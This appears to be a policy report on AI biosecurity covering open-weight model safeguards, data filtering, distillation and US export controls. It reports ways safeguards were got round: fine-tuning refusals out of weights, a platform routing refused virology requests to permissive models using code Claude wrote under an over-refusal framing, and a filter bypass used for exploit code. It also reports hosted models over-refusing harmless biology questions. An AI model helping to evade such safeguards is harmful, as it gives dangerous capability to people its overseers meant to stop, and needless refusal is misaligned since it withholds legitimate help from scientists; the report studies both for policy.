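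Providers also change the safeguards on hosted models after release, and these changes would not reach a downloaded copy. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 45.5% of the hazardous requests when Marshall and colleagues first tested it in 2026 and 73.5% in July. At first the model itself did all the refusing, but by July a separate filter did nearly all of it. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) found that the refusal rate of another hosted model, Grok 4.7, fell from 88.5% to about 80% in a month.

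### Why refusals do not last

Developers usually train a model to refuse certain requests near the end of training, after it has already learned biology. This late training changes how the model responds to those requests but leaves most of the underlying knowledge in place. Someone who has the weights can train the model further to undo the refusals. Blocking all further training is unattractive because companies and researchers use the same process to adapt models to their own language or field.

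SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra show how much a hosted model can depend on safeguards outside its weights. With the separate filters off, an early version rarely refused requests for help evading DNA suppliers' checks. With the full safeguards on, every version refused all of them. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused even without the filters. If OpenAI had published the early version's weights, people could have run the model without the filters, and it would rarely have refused these requests.

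To make refusals harder to remove, some researchers have tried tamper-resistant training, in which developers simulate attempts to undo the safeguards and train the model to withstand them. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2024) reported that models trained this way withstood far more retraining than earlier ones. But *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei, Carlini et al., 2024) found that such protection could fail after fairly small changes to the attack. Developers can test only the attacks they think of, and attackers have as long as they like to find others. At present, tamper-resistant training makes misuse harder, but a government should not accept it as proof that a release is safe.

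### Leaving dangerous material out of training

An attacker cannot recover knowledge from a model that never learned it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this idea for biological threats. The researchers trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text with material related to biological threats removed. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. The models trained on filtered text knew much less about the dangerous topics and did no worse on unrelated tests.

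The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by training the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text about biological threats, over as many as 10,000 steps. The models still showed substantial resistance. Safeguards that developers add after the main training had typically failed within a few dozen steps, and the filtered models lasted more than ten times as long as the best of them. An attacker would also have to find all that text, which is a serious obstacle for a novice but less of one for a state.

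The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool, because filtering removes knowledge but not the ability to read and reason. Many people now use models that search the web, so filtering protects best against someone who does not know what to look for.

The result also may not extend to larger models or to practical help. Kimi K3 is about 400 times as large as the models in the study, and a larger model may be better at working out the missing facts from ordinary science. The researchers tested knowledge with multiple-choice questions and did not measure practical help. In Active Site's laboratory trial, models seemed to help most with growing cells, a routine skill in medical research. Nobody would filter out all text about cell culture, so a filtered model could still give a beginner that sort of help. I expect filtering to work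 better for rare knowledge specific to weapons than for general laboratory skill.

A developer also has to decide on filtering before the main training begins, because it cannot remove the material from a finished model in the same way. Releasing a filtered model does not affect the unfiltered models that people already have.

### Testing the worst version before release

Users can alter published weights, so a developer that tests only the model it plans to release may miss the danger. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers deliberately made a more dangerous version, described in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They trained the model to be as capable as possible at tasks related to biological threats and gave it web access. They also did similar work on hacking.

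The altered model performed worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had placed below its "High" threshold. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but it did not advance the frontier much. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

This is a much better test than counting refusals, because it accounts for people removing the refusals. Regulators could also ask for the result without dictating how a developer builds its model. (Legal duties before release differ from country to country.) But OpenAI's researchers chose the attack, and someone with better data or later methods might get more dangerous help from the same weights.

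The comparison with o3 is also less reassuring than it sounds, because o3 did so well on the virology exam that a model could score lower and still know a great deal. Comparing each new model only with existing open-weight ones also lets small increases in capability add up over successive releases.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot has shown that a leading Chinese developer may choose to remove dangerous material from a model's training. On 24 October the company said it had reduced its new Kimi model's ability to carry out cyberattacks (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot noticed hacking ability rising as it trained the model further, and traced the rise to security material in the general training data and security tasks in later training. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

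The company then compared the released model with a version trained on the full data, including what it had removed, a comparison developers rarely make public. The full-data version solved 90.5% of the tasks in Moonshot's test within three attempts, and the released version solved 81.0%. The failure rate doubled, but the released model can still do most of what Moonshot was trying to limit. Maier adds that outsiders cannot check the result because the test is internal.

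The effect was much smaller than in *Deep Ignorance*, and the timing may be one reason. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so it presumably retained what Kimi K3 had learned in its earliest training. Hacking also overlaps heavily with ordinary programming, a skill Moonshot wanted to keep. Weapons-related biology may be easier to separate from the rest of biology, but this is a guess.

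Moonshot does not want open weights to advance the frontier of hacking ability, and says that Kimi K3.1 Pro remains behind hosted models that have been public for at least three months. In effect, the company has adopted a minimum L for cyberattacks. But this rule does not limit how dangerous a release can be. As hosted models improve, it permits more capable open releases, whether or not anyone has used the three months to prepare.

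Maier describes removing only cyberattack data, and it is not publicly known whether Moonshot also filtered biological or chemical material. The low refusal rates of earlier Kimi models give no reason to assume that it did. But the company has already built the process and published a before-and-after comparison, so other governments could reasonably ask it to do the same for biology.

### The case for publishing weights

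People who publish weights have reasons to do so despite these risks. Mozilla gives examples of what open models make possible. A Māori broadcaster in New Zealand builds speech models for a language with no commercial market, and East African farmers diagnose diseased cassava leaves on a phone with no signal. A Swiss public consortium released a national model along with its training data and code. None of these groups has to depend on a foreign company that might raise its prices or withdraw its service. Open models can also cost less. In Mozilla's September comparison, the best open model was three points behind the best hosted one and cost 60% as much.

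Open weights also make safety research easier, since outsiders can study how a model works and try to break its safeguards without needing the developer's permission. Moonshot argues that open weights also help defenders, for instance when they check old software that rarely gets a security review.

Biologists have a more specific complaint, that hosted models refuse legitimate questions. In late October, Claude Opus 5.5 refused almost all the hazardous requests in SecureBio's tests, but it answered only 37.3% of the harmless and borderline ones. Anthropic had been adjusting its filters, and a week later the model answered 56.7% of them, while its refusal rate for hazardous requests hardly changed. Even then, a scientist with a legitimate but borderline question had a good chance of being refused, and an open-weight model would probably have answered.

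These arguments do not all support publishing the same models. A cassava model that fits on a phone can work without expert virology, and a developer could leave weapons-related biology out of a general model without harming the Māori broadcaster. The difficult cases are researchers who need the dangerous knowledge to develop a vaccine or detect an outbreak. A provider that hosts its model can check who they are and give them more access than the public. A developer that publishes its model's weights has to choose one level of access for everybody, but published models may be the only option for a laboratory in a country that the careful providers do not serve.

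## Can people in a blocked country still use or copy a guarded model?

People in a country that a provider has blocked can often use its model anyway. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, Russia, Iran and some other countries, but scientists and companies in places it does not serve have repeatedly gained access. Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on accounts that the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. In it, Anthropic describes five biological research projects and accuses seven Chinese companies of training their own models on Claude's answers.

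### Five research projects

In all five projects, working scientists or the resellers who served them hid their location or identity from Anthropic.

| Type of research | What the safeguards did | What Claude did |
|---|---|---|
| Making a virus spread more easily and evade immunity | Blocked a grant application | Later edited write-ups of the research |
| How an animal virus adapts to mammals | Kept the work off the stronger models | Helped with data analysis, study design and editing |
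| How a family of viruses evades the immune system | Let it through | Drafted a complete grant application in about an hour |
| Venom molecules, with the stated aim of finding medicines | Let most of it through | Helped build a catalogue and software to optimise the molecules |
| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Let most of it through | Helped with the design work and progress reports |

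Blocking by country failed in every case, at least for a time. Anthropic's biology filter did better because it works the same way wherever the user is. It stopped the first grant application in May 2026, which led investigators to the people behind it. The researcher studying an animal virus exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but only with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which belong to the company's weakest class of models. Anthropic said the filters on its better models left the researcher no other choice. It judged the uplift in this case to be limited and mostly clerical. It gave no such estimate for the other four cases, but said the help it had seen with dual-use work ranged from organising documents to real research assistance.

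The filter let the toxin work through by design, because Anthropic built it to keep novices away from information about known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. These users were experts designing new molecules, largely for medical purposes. The application on immune evasion passed because its stated aim was to weaken a virus. The same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen the virus's ability to evade immunity, and the filter cannot detect which aim a scientist has.

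None of the five projects used Claude Fable or Claude Mythos. Fable's absence could mean that its stricter filters work, or that Anthropic had not yet found the people who got past them.

In the clearest case of hostile intent, which involved conventional weapons, a group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and went back to Claude within hours to find out why. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the group had built simulation tools that worked without Claude.

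### Passing refused requests to another model

The blocked grant application came from a platform that served dozens of life scientists at civilian and military institutions. Claude's refusals annoyed these customers, so the developer added a fallback that sent sensitive requests to a competitor's model when Claude would refuse them.

Anthropic banned the accounts in May, helped take down the networks that supplied them, and warned governments and the other AI companies affected. The operator had access again within days, and the virus research went ahead. Within weeks the platform was routinely sending biology requests to more permissive models, and its developer was testing each new version to ensure that requests Claude normally rejects never reached it. Claude wrote much of the code because the developer had presented the job as a way to reduce excessive refusals.

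A customer of this platform gets the best answer that any willing model can give. When Claude refuses, the customer loses only the difference in quality between the answer Claude could have given and the best permissive model's answer. The customer can also still use Claude for tasks it doesn't refuse, such as statistics and editing. Most tests examine one model at a time, so they don't measure what a customer can do by combining models.

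Anthropic did not name the other model. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points out that it also did not say whether the model answered the requests. The model could be Chinese or American, hosted or open-weight. The BioTIER refusal tests found permissive hosted models in the United States too, so a user need not look abroad for one. The case shows that a permissive provider can undo a stricter one's safeguards, but not that the permissive provider was in a country with weaker laws. If both providers were in the same country, one national rule could cover them both.

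The fallback also leaves the careful provider with less information. Anthropic learned of the virus research because someone had sent Claude requests about it. If the platform had sent those requests to a downloaded model from the start, no provider would have seen them.

### Scientists or weapons makers?

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of states it regards as adversaries and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable potential for misuse, though the company did not say how many. McPhillips's CNN story, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, describes all 35 as potentially concerning, which goes further than Anthropic did.

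Anthropic did not name the countries or institutions involved because doing so could expose the scientists to harm, and it does not claim that any of the scientists meant harm. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told the *New York Times* that a military institution doing this kind of virus research was concerning, but that Anthropic did not know whether anyone meant to turn the research into a weapon.

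Volz's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* includes the views of two former American officials who read Anthropic's report before publication. Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense, called the findings "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using advanced AI. Susan Monarez, a former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, saw real-world evidence of bad actors seeking covert help. Both drew stronger conclusions than Anthropic did, although reading the report did not amount to checking the account records behind it.

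Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that nobody could tell from these cases whether the research was connected to a weapons programme. The pathogens all cause disease naturally somewhere, so there are good reasons to study them. The American military also funds research on infectious diseases. To judge a project, Koblentz would want to know what the scientists had published, what the institution was affiliated with, who funded the work, and whether the country had an active weapons programme.

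The secrecy is also weak evidence of a weapons programme. Koblentz said it could point to one, or to scientists who simply wanted the best tools. A second expert, who asked Gounder for anonymity, thought the cases were compatible with legitimate researchers seeking help that their American and European colleagues already have. Someone in a blocked country has to hide to use Claude for any purpose, even to correct the grammar in a paper. This explains less well why the toxin researcher told Claude to keep the descriptions in official progress reports vague, although ordinary confidentiality might account for it.

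Anthropic is the only source for all of this, and it has something to gain. In *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, Combs quotes a complaint that nobody can verify the company's claims and mentions a wider accusation that AI companies stir up panic to advertise how powerful their models are. But Anthropic also disclosed that a banned operator came back within days and that its own model wrote the code for avoiding its filters, which a company that only wanted to look good would be unlikely to volunteer. These admissions make the basic events easier to believe, but they don't establish what the scientists were doing.

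### Trusted access for biologists

Anthropic concludes that it can safely offer its models' most advanced biological abilities only to users it has reason to trust. In a trusted-access programme, a provider checks who applicants are and where they work, gives approved users abilities that it withholds from the public, and keeps enough records to notice misuse. It can still filter out the most dangerous material for approved users. Access to Claude Mythos already works roughly like this. Axios reported in August that Anthropic was withholding protein design and other research skills in its most capable model from general users. That same week, the company had announced that Claude designed molecules that bind to 14 target proteins, an important step in developing drugs.

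Under such a programme, the provider assesses the person instead of the request. A question about a toxin gives a filter little evidence of why someone is asking, but the provider can check the person's publications, employer and funding, much the same evidence that Koblentz would want. A biologist whom the public filters block could therefore get an answer without the provider loosening those filters for everybody.

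Checks on individuals can miss people who contribute to a weapons programme without knowing it. Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, employed thousands of scientists, and most of them thought they were doing basic or defensive work. Scientists in that position could answer a provider's questions honestly and still pass on what they learned to a weapons programme. The provider therefore has to trust the institution as well as the applicant, which is difficult when the institution is in a hostile or secretive state.

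Weber wants to limit access to trusted researchers in order to exclude scientists from Russia, China and North Korea. An honest virologist in one of those countries would lose legitimate access to guarded models and be left with resellers and permissive models. A trusted-access programme can make a careful provider's own service safer, but its effect on the excluded scientists, like the effect of a refusal, depends on how good the alternatives are.

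### Copying a model through its answers

A company in a blocked country may also want Claude's answers for distillation, to train its own model on them. Developers often distil their own models legitimately, to make a smaller and cheaper version. Anthropic objects to covert copying without permission, usually through large numbers of fake accounts. Its September report gives these minimum counts of exchanges with Claude:

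| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen models) | May to July | 151 million |
| Moonshot (Kimi models) | May to July | 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million |
| Z.ai (GLM models) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi (MiMo models) | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 |

Anthropic also accused SenseTime and MiniMax, without giving totals for them.

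Alibaba's figure works out at about 1.6 million exchanges a day, with a peak of nearly 3 million. It is much higher than the one Anthropic gave American senators in June. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) puts that earlier figure at nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June, through 25,000 fake accounts. The periods overlap, so the figures cannot be added together. The traffic may have grown over the summer, or Anthropic may have become better at recognising it.

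The counts measure how much these companies used Claude, which is only loosely related to how much their models learned. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. According to Anthropic, Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days, displayed the answers as Kimi's, and saved at least some of them for training. Those customers were using a guarded American model without knowing it, and Anthropic thinks one of them was probably connected with the Chinese military.

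The American government supports the general accusation. On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the country's cybersecurity agency published an advisory accusing Chinese developers of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies name DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, and say the activity dates to at least late 2024 and took place "likely with Chinese government awareness" (Associated Press, 2026). They may have relied partly on the AI companies' own records, so this is not fully independent confirmation.

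Prothom Alo's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* reports that in July a senior White House official accused Moonshot of covertly copying Anthropic's most advanced model. If the official meant Mythos, Anthropic's later report does not support the accusation. The company said it had seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or its predecessor, Mythos Preview, neither of which is open to the public, and that Moonshot's relayed requests had gone overwhelmingly to the less capable Opus models.

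### Do dangerous abilities carry over?

Anthropic says its own research found that distillation, training a model on a leading model's answers, can produce a copy that helps people achieve dangerous capabilities in biology or hacking, even if the answers contain little about either subject. It attributes this to the copy picking up general reasoning, which improves performance on nearly every task. The original's safeguards do not carry over to the copy. In February, Anthropic had already warned that the risk multiplies if developers publish the copies openly, because no single government can control where they spread.

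The explanation is plausible because a developer's model has usually been trained on a great deal of biology before distillation begins, and better reasoning would help it use that information. But Anthropic stated the finding without describing the experiment or the size of the effect, so outsiders cannot tell how much the copy gained.

Kimi K3's weakness in hacking suggested that filters can keep specific skills out of a copied model. Anthropic's report gives more direct evidence. Z.ai tried to collect hacking material from Claude Fable while preparing its GLM 5.3 model, but gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results.

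However, Z.ai did not give up on hacking altogether. Its staff turned to another American developer's leading model, with Claude Opus 4.6 in a supporting role, because they judged both models' safeguards to be weaker. The virology platform had a similar fallback, but here the more permissive models were certainly American, and one was Anthropic's own.

### What the accused and the sceptics say

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the advisory as groundless and threatened countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext for suppressing Chinese companies. It called distillation common worldwide, and had said in July that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a translation from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, notes that the ministry flatly denied the practice while arguing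 that it was widespread in both countries. Neither argument is a response to the specific allegation about fake accounts.

The companies have said little. Moonshot declined to comment to CNN on the September report, and Alibaba had not responded to the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, when it covered the June accusation. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, instead quoted Tian Feng, who called the allegations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" behind the American leaders. Tian used to run a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic also accused in September.

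Critics also point to Anthropic's own conduct and interests. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's February accusations alongside the $1.5 billion it had paid to settle a lawsuit by authors who said it had downloaded their books from pirate libraries. In June, another Fortune article linked the Alibaba dispute to Anthropic's planned share listing and its request for tighter export controls. Investors want to know whether competitors can copy the company's product. These criticisms of Anthropic's motives and consistency don't affect whether a copied model is dangerous.

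Independent researchers mostly accept that distillation happens but disagree about how much it matters. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that answers from leading models give a developer an efficient start in teaching its own model to reason, but are far from the main reason for Chinese progress. This is compatible with the view of Dmitri Alperovitch, a cybersecurity executive quoted in Just Security, that distillation is part of the reason for China's rapid progress. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, urges governments to establish how much distillation contributes to the threat before they add restrictions.

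The way developers use their computing power supports the sceptics. Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more of it on experiments than on the final training of their models. They would have little reason to do this if copying had removed the need to find out what works. Michael Kratsios, a White House technology official, has argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as American companies get better at detecting distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

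If American providers stopped distillation completely, downloadable models would probably fall further behind hosted ones, though how much further is uncertain. Chinese developers would still have their own researchers, data, experiments and existing models.

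## Can export controls stop a model at the border?

Export controls restrict what leaves a country. Cremean (2026) describes American export controls as federal regulations on the cross-border movement of goods, services, technology, information and money. If country A is careful and country B is lax, A's export controls can keep A's models from people in B, but they cannot keep a model published in B out of A. To stop that model, B would need export controls of its own, or A would need something closer to an import ban. In June 2026 the American government applied export controls to two of Anthropic's hosted models for 18 days. Some American officials have suggested restricting Chinese open-weight models.

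### From list to licence

Suppose an American company wants to send a colleague abroad a confidential file on how to produce a toxin. The company first checks the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces. BIS keeps a list of dual-use items, including certain pathogens and toxins. The regulations also cover "technology", meaning the information necessary to develop, produce or use a listed item, so the file may need a licence just as a sample of the toxin would.

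The company then checks where the file is going, who will receive it and how they will use it. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) explains that certain biological information can go without a licence to members of the Australia Group, 43 countries that cooperate against the spread of chemical and biological weapons. For most other destinations the company has to apply to BIS, which can take a month or more.

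Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. An American who shows a controlled file to a Canadian in a Manhattan office has exported it to Canada, unless the Canadian is a U.S. permanent resident. The State Department has stricter rules for military technology, including biological agents designed for military use. Those rules require permission for almost any transfer to a foreigner, even one from an allied country.

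BIS can also control items not on its list by sending a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a particular export now needs a licence. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, officials have used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China.

### Published information

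None of these dual-use rules apply to information that is already public and that anyone may pass on. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* explains that controlling such information would be futile and would restrict research and public debate. The exclusion makes sense for a textbook, but it has an odd result for AI models. A developer could need a licence to send secret model weights to one trusted partner abroad, but not to post them online for everyone. Once the weights are public, nobody needs a licence to download them.

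The law may still cover a model's answers. Just Security argues that the law controls information because of its content, whether an engineer or a model produced it. An answer to one user is not a publication, and a model can combine scattered public facts into something that has never been published. The Law Reform Institute, an American research group, asked models from four leading American developers plain questions about military technology. Every model gave information that would probably need government permission in at least one category. The testers did not build anything to check the answers, so the result is better evidence of legal exposure than of danger.

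On this reading, the company that runs a hosted model is the exporter of its answers and could be liable even if a user tricked the model. But when someone runs a downloaded model on their own computer, no provider sends the answer, so there may be no exporter to hold liable.

### The rule of January 2025

In its last days in office, the Biden administration tried to control weights directly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models (those with unpublished weights) to any other country. It made exceptions for companies from the United States and certain allies. Officials worried, among other things, that a model trained on chemical or biological data could help non-experts design and produce weapons.

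BIS exempted open-weight models from the rule, "consistent with its general practice". It also put no new restrictions on using a model over the internet, so that foreign customers could benefit from American models while the weights stayed in secure places. The rule would therefore have helped prevent theft of weights, but not downloads of published weights or misuse of hosted models from abroad.

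Even a closed model did not need a licence if it was less powerful than the best open-weight model, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. This was reasonable, since restricting a model protects little when people can download a better one. But it meant that fewer closed models would need a licence each time open-weight models improved. Open-weight models have recently lagged closed ones by two to ten months, so a closed model might have needed a licence for less than a year.

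Companies never had to comply. In May 2025, two days before the main compliance date, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. A year later, Congress's auditor, the GAO, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the Commerce Department had not taken the steps needed to rescind it. So the rule was still legally in effect, although nobody enforced it and many people describe it as rescinded. The law firm Pillsbury warned exporters that this left them with some legal risk, because the government has five years to bring a case.

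### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners, who used it to defend computer systems. Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it, until further notice, to get an individual licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, in the United States or anywhere else. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

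Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that night, including American customers, even though the rule was about foreigners.

The immediate concern was hacking rather than biology. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Freifeld and Shepardson's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reported that Lutnick's letter mentioned a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries would use the models. But Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received no specific details.

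The two sides disagreed about how serious the problem was. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) quotes David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, who said the bypass could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the bypass narrow and the flaws minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7. If so, foreigners could still get the ability that had prompted the order. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress raised the same doubt in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), which asked Lutnick whether unrestricted open-weight models could do the same things.

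On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos without a licence, and extended the exemption to their foreign employees and Anthropic's. He lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable came back worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company had also promised the government earlier access to new models and quicker warnings about ways round their safeguards.

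The directive therefore worked by putting pressure on one company. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that companies now knew the agency had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate with voluntary testing, S&P Global (2026) reported. Those tools are effective because a company can switch off the models it hosts. A similar letter to the developer of a published model might stop the next release but could not recall the copies people already had.

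Kessler also confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the order and said no such review was required. This lack of review is a weakness if governments want to use the same power for biological risks. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the United States lacks a standard way to assess a dangerous model and a set of proportionate responses. Companies cannot prepare for a test that officials have not described, and other governments have no reason to trust its result.

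### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. One lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach certain foreign military intelligence services. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the use of both as unprecedented. The military intelligence provision covers particular countries, including China and Russia, but the order applied equally to Canadians and Britons.

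A bigger dispute is whether a foreigner who uses a hosted model has received an export. The weights are the clearest case of controllable technology, but Fable's users received only answers to their questions. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had said that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote use. The bill would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

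The government's best reply may be that customers can use distillation to copy some of a model's abilities without seeing its weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* anticipates this argument but finds it weak. The deemed-export rule does not apply to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled person can sometimes work back from it to the controlled source code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make every answer from a model an export.

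The distillation argument is also much stronger against a company making millions of exchanges through fake accounts than against an ordinary customer. Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, which restored the service but did not settle the legal question.

Rozenshtein thought the government had at least a plausible case if it targeted dangerous answers rather than all access. This case would be stronger for biology than it was for hacking, because BIS already controls the information needed to produce listed pathogens and toxins. But a provider would have to recognise such information in an answer, decide whether it was already public and find out who was asking. Just Security notes that experts can take hours to classify a single piece of information, and that users can lie about who and where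 they are. In practice, the provider would rely on much the same filters and account checks it already uses.

A narrower order against the countries Lutnick named would have avoided the worldwide shutdown. But Anthropic already refused to serve China and Russia, and determined users had still got around its country blocks. A licence requirement would add penalties for the provider without giving it a better way to identify those users.

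### The effect on allies

The shutdown also hurt friendly governments and companies. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that allies' cyber capabilities suffered. American organisations were the first to regain access to Mythos. When Anthropic announced the end of the controls, it was still working with the government to extend access to its international partners.

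Foreign developers used the episode to promote their own models. The day after the order, Z.ai released its open-weight GLM 5.2, and a day later the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese company Sakana promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) treats all three as responses to the American order. Training a large model takes much longer than a day or two, so the order could have changed little beyond the timing and marketing of the first two releases. But customers who have lost a service without warning have good reason to want a copy of a model that no foreign government can switch off.

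Such a switch could make misuse easier. GLM 5.2 refused only a third of the hazardous requests in the BioTIER tests, so customers who moved to it from Fable would have left a model with strict biology filters for a much more permissive one. Graylin and Rosenwasser do not estimate how many customers switched because of the order, so this added risk is plausible but unmeasured.

### Where controls can still work

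Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of weights when they publish them, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, places where a government can block many users by controlling a few suppliers. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* makes the stronger claim that export controls can work only where physical chokepoints exist, because enforcement depends on tracking goods by serial number. Existing law and past proposals suggest several places to try applying controls.

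| What a government controls | Effect on a hosted model | Effect on a published open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer needs permission to send copies abroad | None once the weights are public |
| Access and answers | The provider has to filter answers or turn users away | None if people run it on their own machines |
| Advanced chips | Limits where developers can train and run it | Can slow the next model, but not remove existing copies |
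| Expert services | Citizens may not knowingly help a weapons programme abroad | The same |

Chip controls are the best established of these measures. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, partly to hold back military AI. Graylin and Rosenwasser call the controls a failure because Chinese models have since moved closer to the leading American ones, though the gap might have narrowed faster without them. Even with the controls, Chinese open-weight developers are no more than some months behind. The controls are also a crude tool against biological misuse, because the same chips can train a model for translation or for virology.

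Computing power also matters after a model is published, since few individuals own machines that can run one as large as Kimi K3. A government can regulate the companies that rent out such machines or host the model. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues against export controls that miss their aims and for focusing on firms that provide access to models. Regulating those firms would not affect an organised group with its own hardware, or anyone satisfied with a smaller model.

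A government could also act before publication by ending the exemption for open weights and requiring a licence for each release. An article in Just Security objects that developers would then have to check who their users were, which would end open access, and that export controls would do little about misuse at home. Another Just Security article warns that shutting down American open-weight development would lead the rest of the world to use Chinese models without slowing China's progress.

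These objections are strong while Chinese developers publish models as good as any American one, but weaker for a specialised biological tool with no foreign equivalent, because a licence requirement could then delay access to its capabilities everywhere. American export law already allows for this distinction, since BIS can relax controls on an item when comparable ones are available from foreign sources. However, BIS does so case by case and has no established way to compare AI models.

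### When the rules get in the way of safety tests

Export controls can make it harder to find out whether a model is dangerous. A developer testing a model for biological risks may want a foreign specialist to question it and judge the answers. If the answers contain controlled information, showing them to the specialist can count as a deemed export. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that getting a licence can take a month or more, while developers try to finish their tests in weeks. The developer then has to delay the release, use only American testers or risk breaking the law.

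The exclusion for published information seldom helps, because developers keep such results confidential. Posting the dangerous answers online could solve the legal problem under the dual-use rules, but it would defeat the purpose of the test. The Australia Group exemption covers many foreign specialists under those rules, but the military rules have no equivalent for biological agents. An American tester might also worry about a ban on services that could assist a biological weapons programme, although Bloomfield and colleagues think the ban should not apply to honest safety work.

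OpenAI complained of the same problem in October 2025, when it told the White House that export controls were among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing". Bloomfield and colleagues mostly use hypothetical cases and do not identify a test that a developer abandoned, so it is hard to say how much safety work the rules have prevented. They propose only clear guidance and a narrow exemption for approved organisations that screen their staff, keep records and accept audits. They would keep the underlying controls, partly because a developer that could be liable for its model's answers has more reason to test it.

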